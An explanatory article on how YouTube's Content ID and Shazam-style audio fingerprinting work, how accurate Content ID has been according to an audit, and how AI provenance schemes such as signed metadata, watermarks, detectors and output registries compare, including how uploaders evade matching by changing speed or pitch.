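# What copyright matching systems show about enforcing AI provenance against people who want to evade it

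## How do copyright matching and AI provenance schemes work?

Copyright matching systems automatically compare uploaded audio and video with a database of works that rights holders have registered. Platforms use them to find unlicensed copies, and the best-known system, Content ID, has run on YouTube since 2007. AI provenance schemes are newer and more varied. They aim to show where a piece of content came from, chiefly whether an AI system made or altered it. Some put a hidden signal into generated images or sound, some attach a signed record to the file, and others try to infer the origin from the content alone.

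Both kinds of system have to classify far more files than people could review, and both face motivated adversaries, meaning people who gain from defeating a scheme and will put effort into it. Copyright matching determines whether an upload is a copy of a known work by comparing it with the original. Most AI provenance schemes have to determine what kind of process made a work that nobody has seen before, usually without an original for comparison.

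### Why YouTube built Content ID

Viacom, the American media conglomerate, sued YouTube for $1 billion on 13 March 2007, four months after Google bought the site for $1.65 billion. English football's Premier League and the music publisher Bourne filed a class action that May. The two suits concerned about 79,000 clips, according to the Second Circuit's ruling on both appeals, *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012).

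YouTube's defence was a "safe harbour" in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act protects a company that stores files for its users from damages if it does not know of the infringing items, removes them quickly once it learns of them or receives a notice, and takes no direct profit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The appeal court held that the knowledge had to concern specific clips, but it sent the case back because a jury could reasonably have found that YouTube had such knowledge. The safe harbour left copyright owners to find copies themselves. Digital Trends' *YouTube Video Identification Goes Beta* pointed out when the new system appeared that many owners lacked the time and resources to do this.

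YouTube already automatically blocked exact copies of videos it had removed for infringement. It computed a hash, a short code derived from a file's bytes, for every removed video and rejected any upload with the same hash. Google described this system in its announcement of 15 October 2007, quoted in Dilanchian's *Beware of Google bearing copyright tips*. Saving the same clip at a slightly different quality produces a different file and a different hash, so the system can only have stopped people who re-uploaded the file unchanged.

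The October announcement introduced Video Identification, a more forgiving system that fingerprints video images. A fingerprint is a compact description computed from the audio or video, without adding anything to the file. It lets a system recognise the same recording even when the file has changed. YouTube had added audio fingerprinting from Audible Magic earlier the same year, according to TechNewsWorld's *Google Shields Own Backside With Antipiracy Filter*.

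The launch also gave owners a new option, which was to leave a copy up and take a share of the advertising revenue from its page (BetaNews, *Google Launches New Copyright Protection on YouTube*, 2007). By August 2008 the system had more than 300 partners, according to King (2008), the YouTube product manager in charge. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Content ID, puts the volume at roughly 2.5 billion claims in 2025 and the money distributed to rights holders at over $12 billion as of 2024. A claim is an assertion of rights over an upload, usually made automatically after a match. More than 90% of YouTube's copyright enforcement now ends with the owner earning from the video rather than removing it, so a match is worth money to whoever makes the claim.

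### From upload to claim

A record label that wants Content ID to cover a new single first needs access, which YouTube gives only to owners of exclusive rights in a substantial body of material that users frequently upload. Smaller labels and independent artists often go through a distributor or a rights-management firm, for a fee or a cut of the revenue. A label with access supplies a reference file, which YouTube compares with uploads. The label also declares which rights it holds (in the recording or the underlying composition), in which countries, and what YouTube should do with matching videos.

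YouTube's system computes a fingerprint from the reference file and stores it in a database. When somebody uploads a wedding video with the single playing in the background, the system fingerprints the upload the same way and searches the database for a match. For music, Arnórsson and colleagues describe two stages. Audio ID first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, Melody ID looks for the same tune, which can catch a cover version. One upload can still receive several claims, for example one from Sony Music Entertainment for the recording and another from the publisher Warner Chappell for the composition.

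A match produces a claim, which triggers an action the rights holder chose in advance. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three actions: blocking the video, monetising it with advertisements (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader), or tracking how many people watch it. The action can vary by country, so the same wedding video can earn money for the label in one country and be blocked in another.

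Nobody in this chain checks that the claim is legally sound. Rights holders supply the ownership details, YouTube does not ask them when a copyright expires, and errors come to light mainly when an uploader disputes a claim. Matching accuracy, the share of reported matches that name the right work, is therefore different from enforcement accuracy, which is how often the action taken is the one the law or the platform's rules call for. If a pianist uploads a performance of a piece long out of copyright, and Melody ID correctly recognises the tune from somebody's reference file, the claim is wrong even though the match is right. The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues found that matching accuracy was generally good and enforcement accuracy was a good deal worse.

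### A fingerprint made of peaks

YouTube keeps the workings of Content ID secret, and most firms in the business do the same with their systems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) attribute this secrecy to the money at stake. They instead studied one of the few published methods, the one behind Shazam, the phone app that identifies a song playing in a room. This is a reasonable substitute because commercial identification systems use fingerprints of this type, according to the university teaching pages of AudioLabs. It shows how such a matcher can work, but Content ID may work differently.

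Wang set out the method in 2003 in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. It starts from a spectrogram, a chart of a sound with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis, and energy shown by shading. The algorithm keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them, and discards how loud each peak was. The result is a scatter of dots that Wang compares to a star field.

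Peaks are worth keeping because they tend to survive changes to the audio. Background chatter adds some peaks and masks others, but the strongest stay where they were. Turning up the bass changes a peak's height but generally not its position.

A single dot does little to identify a song, though. If the chart has 1,024 frequency bands, the band of one peak supplies 10 bits, and nearly every song will have a peak in that band somewhere. So the algorithm takes one peak as an anchor, pairs it with several peaks that come shortly afterwards, and records a hash of three numbers for each pair: the first frequency, the second frequency and the time gap between them. This hash describes a moment of sound, unlike the whole-file hash that YouTube used for blocking exact re-uploads. At 10 bits per number it holds 30 bits, which makes it about a million times more specific than one peak. The database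 stores each hash with the name of the track and the time at which the anchor occurs in it. That time is not part of the hash because a clip can begin anywhere in a song.

Suppose song A has peaks at 500 Hz (40.0 seconds into the song), 800 Hz (40.3 seconds), 600 Hz (40.7 seconds) and 1,000 Hz (41.1 seconds). The algorithm pairs each peak with the next two and stores a hash for each pair. Later, someone uploads a video in which this passage begins five seconds after the start, with a person talking over it. The speech masks the 1,000 Hz peak and adds a stray one at 900 Hz, 5.9 seconds into the video. The upload's four peaks give five hashes, and the algorithm looks each one up.

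| Hash from the upload | Time in upload | Where the database has it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz, 800 Hz, 0.3 s | 5.0 s | Song A, 40.0 s | 35.0 s |
| 500 Hz, 600 Hz, 0.7 s | 5.0 s | Song A, 40.0 s | 35.0 s |
| 800 Hz, 600 Hz, 0.4 s | 5.3 s | Song A, 40.3 s | 35.0 s |
| 800 Hz, 900 Hz, 0.6 s | 5.3 s | Song B, 112.4 s | 107.1 s |
| 600 Hz, 900 Hz, 0.2 s | 5.7 s | Song B, 18.0 s | 12.3 s |

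Song A and Song B both have more than one hit, so counting hits alone would not be a reliable test. The last column distinguishes them by showing the offset, which is the difference between the time in the song and the time in the upload. If the upload contains Song A, every true hit on it must have the same offset. Three hits on Song A share an offset of 35.0 seconds, while the two hits on Song B have different offsets, as coincidental hits usually do. A track's score is the largest number of its hits that share one offset.

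Real audio produces far more hashes, and someone still has to decide how high a score must be to count as a match. Wang collects the scores that wrong tracks reach by chance, adjusts for the number of tracks in the database, picks a tolerable false alarm rate (such as 0.1% or 0.01%) and sets the threshold to meet it. The people who run such a matcher therefore partly choose its error rate.

A hash made from a pair of peaks survives only if both peaks do. If each peak has a probability *p* of surviving, a given pair has a probability of only *p*². The algorithm compensates by pairing each anchor with many partners. With *F* partners, the chance that an anchor yields at least one usable hash is *p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*F*]. For *p* = 0.5 and *F* = 10, that is 0.4995, almost the same as the 0.5 for a single peak, but it requires about ten times the storage.

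Wang tested the algorithm against noise by mixing song excerpts with a recording of a noisy pub and searching a database of 10,000 tracks. It recognised half of the 15-second excerpts even when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music, and it could match a track on as little as 1 or 2% of the hashes. These tests did not cover deliberate attempts to hide a song. Playing a track slightly faster changes all three numbers in a hash at once, a weakness that uploaders found.

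The method also recognises only recordings that are already in the database. Wang did not expect it to work on live performances, and when an artist has recorded several versions of a song, it picks out the exact one. This limit is the important one for AI provenance, because a newly generated song has peaks and hashes like any other, but the database has nothing for them to match, and nothing in them marks the song as machine-made.

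Mistakes do more harm in a copyright filter than in a phone app that uses the same method to recognize music. The app's makers can assume that the clip is some known song, so a wrong guess matters little. A filter's operators can't assume that an upload matches anything. Saadatpanah and colleagues wrote that nearly all uploads contain nothing protected and that operators therefore have to tune their systems conservatively. "Nearly all" may be too strong for music, since Arnórsson and colleagues estimate that at least half of YouTube's roughly 15 billion videos contain some music. Even so, a filter has to return "no match" routinely, and a false match harms an uploader who has done nothing wrong.

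### Four ways to establish that content is AI-made

Public debate tends to conflate AI provenance techniques. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the European Union and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant only hidden signals and sometimes meant every method of tracking where content came from. These methods test for different things. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) distinguishes whether AI may have been used from whether a record of origin can be verified. Enforcers also have to consider who must cooperate, what someone must store, and what it means when a check finds nothing.

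**Signed metadata** is a record of origin attached to a file and protected by a cryptographic signature. The main standard, which users see as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press on its steering committee. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about how the file was made, ties it to the content with a hash and signs it. The signature proves who signed the manifest, and checking it reveals any later change to the statements or the content. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that a signature does not prove the statements are true, so believing them depends on how far one trusts the signer.

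Signed metadata works only if the toolmaker signs the file, editing programs and platforms preserve the record, and whoever checks it has an up-to-date list of trustworthy signers. The record is normally stored inside the file, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip it out. Because signing is also voluntary, a missing record means very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a record as evidence but its absence as no evidence either way. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion only if ordinary photographs and recordings carried records too. The internet is a long way from meeting that condition.

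A **watermark** is a hidden signal put into content when it is made, which a detector can later find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a faint pattern across the pixels in images, a faint pattern in the sound wave in audio, and a slight bias in the choice of words in text. Because the signal is in the content, it can survive an upload that strips the metadata. The company running the generator has to embed the watermark before release, and someone with the detector has to be willing to run it. Watermarking requires little storage, only the detector and any secret key, plus a lookup table if the watermark carries an identifier that points to a fuller record.

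A negative result from a watermark detector has several possible explanations. A person may have made the content, a generator that adds no watermark or a different one may have made it, or somebody may have removed the watermark. How informative the result is depends on how many generators take part. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks (Google, Meta and Amazon), and only Amazon offered the public a way to check for them. More companies have probably done so since, because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. For systems already on the market before August 2026, this duty took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026).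 The Act doesn't specify a technique or set a threshold for how robust a mark must be.

An **AI detector** is a classifier, trained on examples of generated and human-made material, that infers from the content alone whether AI made it. Its operator stores the trained model but no record of particular works. Because it needs no cooperation from anyone, it is the only one of the four that can assess output from an openly available model whose user does not want to mark it. Its verdict is a statistical guess, and a negative one means only that the classifier found none of the traces it had learned to recognise. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite research showing precision below 70% on hard test sets. They also see a paradox in that the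 rare misses of the best detectors will do the most damage, because people will trust those detectors most.

An **output registry** is the AI provenance scheme most similar to Content ID. The company that runs a generator stores a fingerprint of everything it produces in a database, and platforms compare uploads with those fingerprints. This works like copyright matching because there is a known original to compare the upload with. The company has to take part and give platforms access, but the user who made the content can opt out only by altering it. A negative result means only that no participating generator has produced anything close enough to match, so it doesn't show that a person made the work.

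False matches become more likely as a registry grows, because each lookup compares the upload with every entry and each comparison carries a small risk of error. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service holding millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, or lower. At that rate, a registry of one million items would return a false match for about one upload in ten, and a registry of ten million would return an average of one per upload, assuming the comparisons are independent. Young and colleagues do not consider fingerprinting a way to get high-confidence results, and they recommend that a person review possible matches.

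The schemes can also be combined. Under the C2PA standard, a checker can use a watermark or a fingerprint to look up a manifest that is missing from a file. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a file with all three protections, and judged only 20 of them good enough to report with high confidence. All 20 required the file's hash to match the one in the signed manifest exactly. A watermark can therefore restore the full record if somebody strips the manifest but leaves the content alone. If a platform re-encodes the file, as many do, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hashes will no longer match and the result will get a lower confidence grade.

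### Errors, evasion and forgery

A false positive is a flag on something that should not be flagged, and a false negative is a failure to flag something that should be. On YouTube, a copyright claim against a video whose maker owns all the music in it is a false positive. So is a label that marks a person's own song or photograph as machine-made. Raising the score required for a match, or the confidence a detector needs before it flags something, reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

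A scheme that finds no signal makes an error only if it claims to have ruled out AI. Young and colleagues call a file "indeterminate" when the checks cannot establish its origin. If a platform displays nothing in such cases, viewers may still think the file has passed a test.

Evasion means deliberately causing a false negative by changing content so that a matcher or detector misses it. Forgery means giving content a mark or record of origin that it should not have. Young and colleagues describe one attack that uses both. The attacker generates an image, strips out its manifest and watermark, and signs it again with a stolen certificate and a statement that a camera took it. In another attack they describe, the attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool truthfully records that AI altered part of the picture, so nothing is forged, but a platform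 that shows only a short "AI" label then discredits a real photograph.

Two kinds of adversary carry out these attacks. The first is the uploader who hides where material came from. In copyright, this person posts a film clip or a song and wants it to stay up, ideally while earning the advertising income. With AI material, the uploader wants a generated picture, voice or song to pass as a recording of something real or as a person's work. The uploader needs only a false negative, and can keep trying variations until one gets through.

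The other adversary is the claimant who asserts a false origin. On YouTube, false claimants say that someone else's music is theirs so they can collect the revenue from other people's videos or block them. In AI provenance the motives are more mixed. Some claimants want real footage to look synthetic so that nobody believes it, and others want credit for work they did not make. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, study the second group and find the obvious defences inadequate. A signed timestamp shows who registered an image first, but that person may not have made it. A false claimant can also add a second watermark to an image that already has one, so that both parties can point to a watermark. They propose deriving the image's random starting point from the author's identity during generation, so that people can claim only images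 generated from their own starting points.

A copyright reference file shows only that the claimant has a copy of the recording, so it offers no such guarantee, and YouTube has to take the statement of ownership largely on trust. Its safeguards are the entry requirements and a warning that owners who repeatedly make erroneous claims [can lose access to Content ID](#).

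## How accurate has Content ID been?

By YouTube's own figures, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed only 0.51% of them, or 12,840,608. They won 67.42% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those wins reversed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Appeals would raise the number somewhat, since uploaders who lost a dispute and then appealed won three times out of four.

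The matcher makes almost all claims automatically. Rights holders made only 0.31% of claims by hand in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The dispute rate has been steady. In the first half of 2021, the earliest period for which YouTube (2021) published figures, uploaders disputed 3,698,019 of 722,649,569 claims, again 0.51%.

### Why 0.35% is not an error rate

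This count includes a wrong claim only if the uploader disputes it. Even if every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, estimating the total number of wrong claims would require knowing what share of them uploaders successfully dispute, and YouTube has published no estimate of that share.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders get reversed | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
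| All of them | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 866 million | 35% |

The supposition is also doubtful because an uploader can win a dispute over a valid claim. YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz (2023) in which claimants released 8 of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 lapse. A claimant who owns the music but doesn't reply loses just as one who never owned it would. Errors also go uncounted when a claimant rejects a valid dispute and the uploader gives up.

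No neutral party decides most of these cases. YouTube has written that it is not in a position to determine who holds a copyright or whether an uploader has a licence. Only 10,698 claims from 2025 reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so at most about one claim in 23 million reached a court.

YouTube nevertheless treats the low dispute rate as good news. Its announcement *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) highlighted the low level of disputes, especially for automatic detection tools. Its first transparency report acknowledged that errors occur, then immediately noted that uploaders had disputed fewer than 1% of claims. The Kluwer Copyright Blog commentary *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) used the same figures as a guide to how many claims are unjustified.

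The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called the inference "laughable". Creators had told the group that they accept claims they believe to be wrong because they fear losing their channels. These anecdotes show that an undisputed claim may still be wrong, but not how many wrong claims go unchallenged.

YouTube's second argument is that uploaders dispute manual claims about twice as often as automatic ones, a difference it credits to its years of tuning. In the second half of 2022, they disputed over 0.9% of manual claims and under 0.5% of automatic ones. But rights holders use manual claims for videos that the matcher missed, and YouTube says one of the main reasons for a miss is that the video uses the work only briefly. It is easier to argue that using a two-second clip was lawful than that using a whole song was, so manual claims would probably draw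 more disputes even if people and software were equally careful.

### Uploading music with a known legal status

Measuring Content ID's accuracy directly requires uploading music whose legal status is already known and seeing what the system does with it. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with 15,740 videos, each a blank screen with a recording playing. They kept the videos private, but confirmed from the data YouTube sends to an uploader's account that Content ID had scanned every one. Their figures come from a draft dated July 2026 and could still change. The main results match those in an earlier conference abstract on the same audit, *Out of Tune?* by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, which put both over-enforcement and under-enforcement at 45%.

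The largest test used 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings. The researchers drew them from a pool of 907,473 Spotify tracks in 6,201 genres, making sure to include both obscure and popular tracks, and uploaded a 30-second excerpt of each in December 2023. A perfect system with all the world's music in its database would have claimed all 4,000. Content ID claimed 2,186, or 54.7%.

When Content ID made a claim, it nearly always named the right work. The researchers compared the title and artist in each claim with Spotify's and confirmed 1,989 claims that way. They gave the remaining 197 to a language model with web search, which accepted 152 and rejected 45. That makes 2,141 correct claims out of 2,186, a matching accuracy of 97.9%. Outsiders can't see the reference files, so a few of the 45 may be correct matches to mislabelled files. The language model may also have accepted some claims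 that named a different recording of the same song.

Even so, the 2.1% of claims that named the wrong work is about six times the 0.35% that disputes overturn. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the test weighted obscure tracks and hits equally, while real uploaders use hits far more. Still, the comparison suggests that counting successful disputes misses most errors, even for ordinary commercial music.

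### Why Content ID missed nearly half

The other 1,814 recordings drew no claim. For each one, an outside observer cannot tell whether the matcher failed to recognise a recording it had on file, the matcher had no usable file, or the owner had chosen not to claim.

Arnórsson and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the shortfall the matcher could explain. They took a range from a 2007 study by two Google engineers, Weinstein and Moreno, of a music matcher similar to Content ID's. It recognised about 90% of tracks in its hardest tests, with degraded ten-second clips, and 99.7% when it had the full track. In the audit, Content ID correctly claimed 0.547 × 0.979, or 53.5%, of the protected recordings. Dividing by the recognition rate gives the share of correct claims among recordings that the technology could have detected:

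- 0.535 ÷ 0.997 = 53.7%, if the matcher almost never fails
- 0.535 ÷ 0.90 = 59.5%, if it fails one time in ten

Even with the weaker matcher, about 40% of the recordings it could have detected received no correct claim. The range comes from an old study of a related system and is only a rough guide to Content ID. But the matcher would have to be far worse than the range suggests to explain most of the misses.

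The difference between large and small labels supports the same conclusion. Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major groups (Universal, Sony and Warner) and about 51% of the rest. Part of that gap is because major-label tracks tend to be more popular. Among recordings of average popularity, after adjusting for country of registration, the figures were about 90% and 58%. The same matcher processed excerpts of the same length from both groups, so short excerpts can't easily explain the difference.

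Popularity mattered much more for independent recordings than for major-label ones. Going from the least to the most popular track raised the chance of a claim by 67 percentage points for independent recordings and about 25 points for major-label ones. The major labels appear to have registered nearly everything they own, while independent music tends to be in the database only if it is popular.

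Only 7,626 organisations had access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 of them used it. DistroKid, one of the distributors that register recordings for independent artists, charges $4.95 per single per year and keeps 20% of what Content ID collects, so an artist with ten little-heard singles could easily pay more than they earn. Some small labels get their recordings into the database through the majors' distribution businesses, which helps explain why the three majors' names appeared on more than a third of all claims in the test, although only about 8% of the tracks were theirs.

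Some owners will have decided that these terms weren't worth the trouble, and others may not know that Content ID exists or may be happy for people to use their music. The 1,814 misses therefore shouldn't all be counted as failures of enforcement. But some owners want access and can't get it. When the US Copyright Office reviewed the law in 2020, one complaint about YouTube's entry rules was that "the little guy need not apply".

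Missing reference files are a less convincing explanation when the owner is a Hollywood studio. In 2025 Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising campaigns, identified more than 9,000 apparent copyright violations on YouTube, with over 250 million views in total. They included films still in cinemas, Netflix exclusives and live college football, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows at any given moment*. More than 200,000 people watched a pirated copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* in the days after it opened, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood’s summer blockbusters* (2025). Studios are among the owners Content ID was built for, and a full-length film is not a brief excerpt. Evasion is therefore the more likely reason, and Adalytics found that uploaders had cropped and manipulated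 footage.

YouTube answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion potentially infringing videos in the past year. That figure doesn't address the criticism, because it leaves out the copies Content ID missed. YouTube also said it did not track how many of the videos it removes at owners' request are recent full-length films, according to TipRanks' *Adalytics finds pirated movies including blockbusters on YouTube, NYT reports*. That number would at least have shown how often studios find copies that Content ID has missed.

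The Adalytics figure can't give a miss rate either, because nobody knows how many pirated films Content ID stopped over the same period. Some of the 9,000 may be copies that the owner has claimed and chosen to earn money from, which a viewer can't tell apart from missed ones. A studio would have little reason to do that with a film still in cinemas, but it might with an old episode of *Family Guy*.

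### Claims on music that nobody should claim

Arnórsson and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, false claims, by uploading 790 classical recordings for which any claim would be wrong. The compositions were out of copyright, and the performers or publishers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID. Nearly half came from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and others were piano pieces that Bernd Krueger had produced with notation software.

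Content ID claimed 359 of the 790 recordings (45.4%). Some received more than one claim, for a total of 417. Of these claims, 386 (92.6%) identified the right composition, but none identified the right recording. For instance, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might be identified as another artist's 2010 recording.

The researchers treat this as further evidence that the matching works and the database is at fault, which seems too generous to the matcher. Of the 417 claims, 295 asserted rights in a recording, and each time the matcher had mistaken one performance for another. A label that registered its own 2010 recording had done nothing wrong. The test was severe because the freely licensed recordings should not have been in the database, so any claim to a recording was bound to be false. Still, the system could have returned "no match", as it did for 431 of the videos.

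This mistake is easy to make with classical music, because many artists record the same notes at similar speeds. Wang's published algorithm can usually distinguish such performances, which suggests that Content ID accepts looser matches. Looser matching has the advantage of also catching copies that an uploader has altered. YouTube has written that the search for transformed copies must not go so far that it also matches similar works, but it evidently does with classical recordings.

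The 45% therefore shouldn't be applied to YouTube as a whole. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.35%, because it is the share of unclaimable recordings that drew a claim, whereas the dispute figures give the share of claims that somebody got reversed. An overall error rate can look small even when one group of users bears most of the errors. Of 1,000 uploads with music, say 20 are free classical recordings and 980 are protected commercial ones. At the audit's rates, Content ID would wrongly claim 9 of the 20 and claim, rightly or wrongly, about 536 of the 980. Those 9 would make up under 2% of all claims, yet a pianist who uploads only public-domain music would face claims on nearly half their videos.

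### Correct matches with the wrong rights attached

The remaining 122 claims on the classical recordings asserted rights in a composition. The matcher identified the right piece in 109 of them, but the pieces were out of copyright. In 78 of the 122, the rights information gave a title or composer that belonged to a different work from the one named in the claim. One piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, was listed as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers suspect that one frequent claimant made false entries deliberately, but many errors can occur without bad intent.

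YouTube has described how Content ID comes to make mistaken claims. A television news channel supplied a reference file that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other news channels and creators who had used the footage, and against NASA's own channel. In another of YouTube's examples, a talk show registers a whole episode containing a clip from a guest's new film, and the system claims the filmmaker's official upload. In both cases the footage matches, but whoever supplied the file doesn't own everything in it, and a single bad file can affect thousands of videos.

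YouTube uses staff and software to look for such files and asks the rights holder to review any that seem suspect. If YouTube removes a file, it releases all the claims that came from it. These corrections don't require an uploader to file a dispute, so the dispute figures leave out these errors too.

Differences in national copyright law cause a subtler version of the problem. In the EU, copyright in a composition lasts until 70 years after the composer's death. In the US, the term for older works depends mainly on when and how they were published. All of Shostakovich's music is protected in the EU until 2045, but in the US his First Symphony, published in 1927, is already in the public domain, while his Fifth, from 1939, is not. A claim on the First Symphony should therefore apply in the EU but not in the US.

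Arnórsson and colleagues tested this with 630 compositions by 22 composers, all protected in the EU and some in the public domain in the US. They determined each work's US copyright status from publication dates, the notes of an online score library and a language model with web search, and the three methods agreed closely. Of 641 claim records for works in the public domain in the US, 315 (49%) still applied there. For works protected in the US, 62% of claim records applied there.

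Some composers' publishers make broader claims than others, so the researchers also compared works by the same composer. The difference between protected and free works then shrank to between 6 and 9 percentage points. Publishers appear to set one territory for a composer's whole catalogue and not change it. The sample contains only works on which Content ID had made a claim to the composition, so the 49% doesn't measure how often free works are claimed.

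Better fingerprinting would correct only some of these mistakes. It would help distinguish one pianist from another and catch more altered films, but it could not supply recordings that independent labels never registered or determine whether a symphony's copyright has expired in the United States. In the audit, the mistakes involving commercial music and territorial rights appear to stem mainly from which rights holders were in the database and what claimants had entered.

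### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

In one well-known case, a correct AI provenance signal led to a misleading label. In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" when the person posting disclosed the use of AI, or when the file carried one of the standard markers that AI tools write into their output.

Photographers soon complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label was appearing on real photographs. Some had used an AI feature in an editing program for minor retouching, and the program had recorded this in the file. The marker was accurate and Meta detected it correctly, but people who see "Made with AI" on a photograph are likely to conclude that the scene never happened. Young and colleagues warned that an attacker could discredit a genuine picture by making a trivial AI edit, and in 2024 these photographers accidentally did this to their own pictures.

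If an evaluation measured only whether Meta had found the markers, these labels would count as successes, just as a correctly named Haydn piece counts as a good match in the audit. Meta conceded in July 2024 that the labels had not always matched people's expectations, and changed the wording to "AI info". In September, it moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI tools had edited rather than generated. This was fairer to photographers who had retouched a blemish, but it also made it easier to overlook AI edits that change what a picture shows.

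## How do uploaders evade copyright matching?

The audit of Content ID used unaltered recordings, so it shows little about uploaders who disguise songs. An uploader can disguise a song by changing its speed or pitch. This takes seconds in an audio editor, and a listener will still recognise the song.

### What a change of speed does to a fingerprint

Speeding up a recording raises every frequency and shortens every time gap by the same factor. If a song plays 6% faster, a 1,000 Hz tone becomes 1,060 Hz and a one-second gap becomes 1 ÷ 1.06 = 0.943 seconds. This changes both frequencies and the time gap in a Shazam-type hash. If the matcher divides the range from 0 to 4,000 Hz into 1,024 bands, each band is about 4 Hz wide, so the 1,000 Hz peak moves by about 15 bands. When the matcher looks up the new hash, it finds either nothing or a different song that happens to have the same hash.

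Editing software can also change pitch and tempo separately. A pitch shift multiplies the frequencies but keeps the recording the same length, while a time stretch changes only the tempo. The table shows the effect of each change on the first hash of Song A from the earlier example.

| Change | First frequency | Second frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 Hz | 800 Hz | 0.300 s |
| Speed up by 6% | 530 Hz | 848 Hz | 0.283 s |
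| Raise pitch by 6%, same length | 530 Hz | 848 Hz | 0.300 s |
| Raise tempo by 6%, same pitch | 500 Hz | 800 Hz | 0.283 s |

Changing the tempo also lowers the song's score, which depends on hits sharing one time offset. If the upload runs 6% fast, the offset grows by 0.06 seconds with every second of the upload, reaching 0.6 seconds after ten seconds. Any hashes that still match will therefore have different offsets.

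### Shifts and ratios

Matchers can allow for these changes because multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale: log(*a* × *f*) = log *a* + log *f*. On an ordinary frequency axis, a 6% speed-up moves the 500 Hz peak by 30 Hz and the 800 Hz peak by 48 Hz, which stretches the pattern of peaks. On a logarithmic axis, where every octave takes up the same space, both peaks move the same distance, about one semitone (the step from one piano key to the next), so the pattern keeps its shape along the frequency axis.

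*A local fingerprinting approach for audio copy detection* (2013) uses a version of this idea. Its method represents sound as an image with all the octaves folded into one. A pitch shift slides the image around the circular pitch axis, and a tempo change stretches or squeezes it along the time axis.

One way to use this property is to try many shifts. A patent, *System and method for adding pitch shift resistance to an audio fingerprint*, describes computing several fingerprints of the same track, each at a different pitch shift. To cover speeds from 20% slower to 20% faster in steps of 1%, a system needs 41 versions of every track in the database, or 41 searches for every upload. Each search also adds another chance of a false match. If one search has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, 41 searches have a combined rate of up to about 0.4%. The operator can lower this rate by requiring a higher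 match score, but the system will then miss more real copies.

The alternative is to store ratios, which don't change when the song is sped up. Song A's first two peaks move from 500 and 800 Hz to 530 and 848 Hz, but the ratio between them is still 1.6. A ratio of time gaps requires a third peak. Song A's second and third peaks come 0.3 and 0.7 seconds after the first, and the speed-up shortens these gaps to 0.283 and 0.660 seconds, keeping their ratio at 0.43. *Audio Denoising for Robust Audio Fingerprinting* (2022) traces this approach to a 2014 design that used groups of three peaks. A later design, QuadFP, uses groups of four.

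Ratios discard information, though, so more songs share each value. Peaks at 500 and 800 Hz, for example, give the same ratio as peaks at 1,000 and 1,600 Hz. Adding peaks to the group makes the hash more distinctive but more fragile, because every peak in the group has to survive. If each peak has a 50% chance of surviving, a pair survives 25% of the time, a group of three 12.5% and a group of four about 6%. QuadFP compensates by computing more groups from the upload than from the reference track and then filtering out bad candidates, which takes more computation.

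### How well the improved matchers work

QuadFP's developers tested it on a database of 100,000 tracks, with tempos between 70% and 130% of the original. According to a review of earlier work in *PeakNetFP* (Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues, 2025), it identified 92.9% of ten-second clips but only 28.1% of 2.5-second clips. Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues also built their own copy of QuadFP and tested it on a wider range of tempos. The copy did well when the tempo changed by up to 10%, but at half tempo it identified only 3.6% of the ten-second clips.

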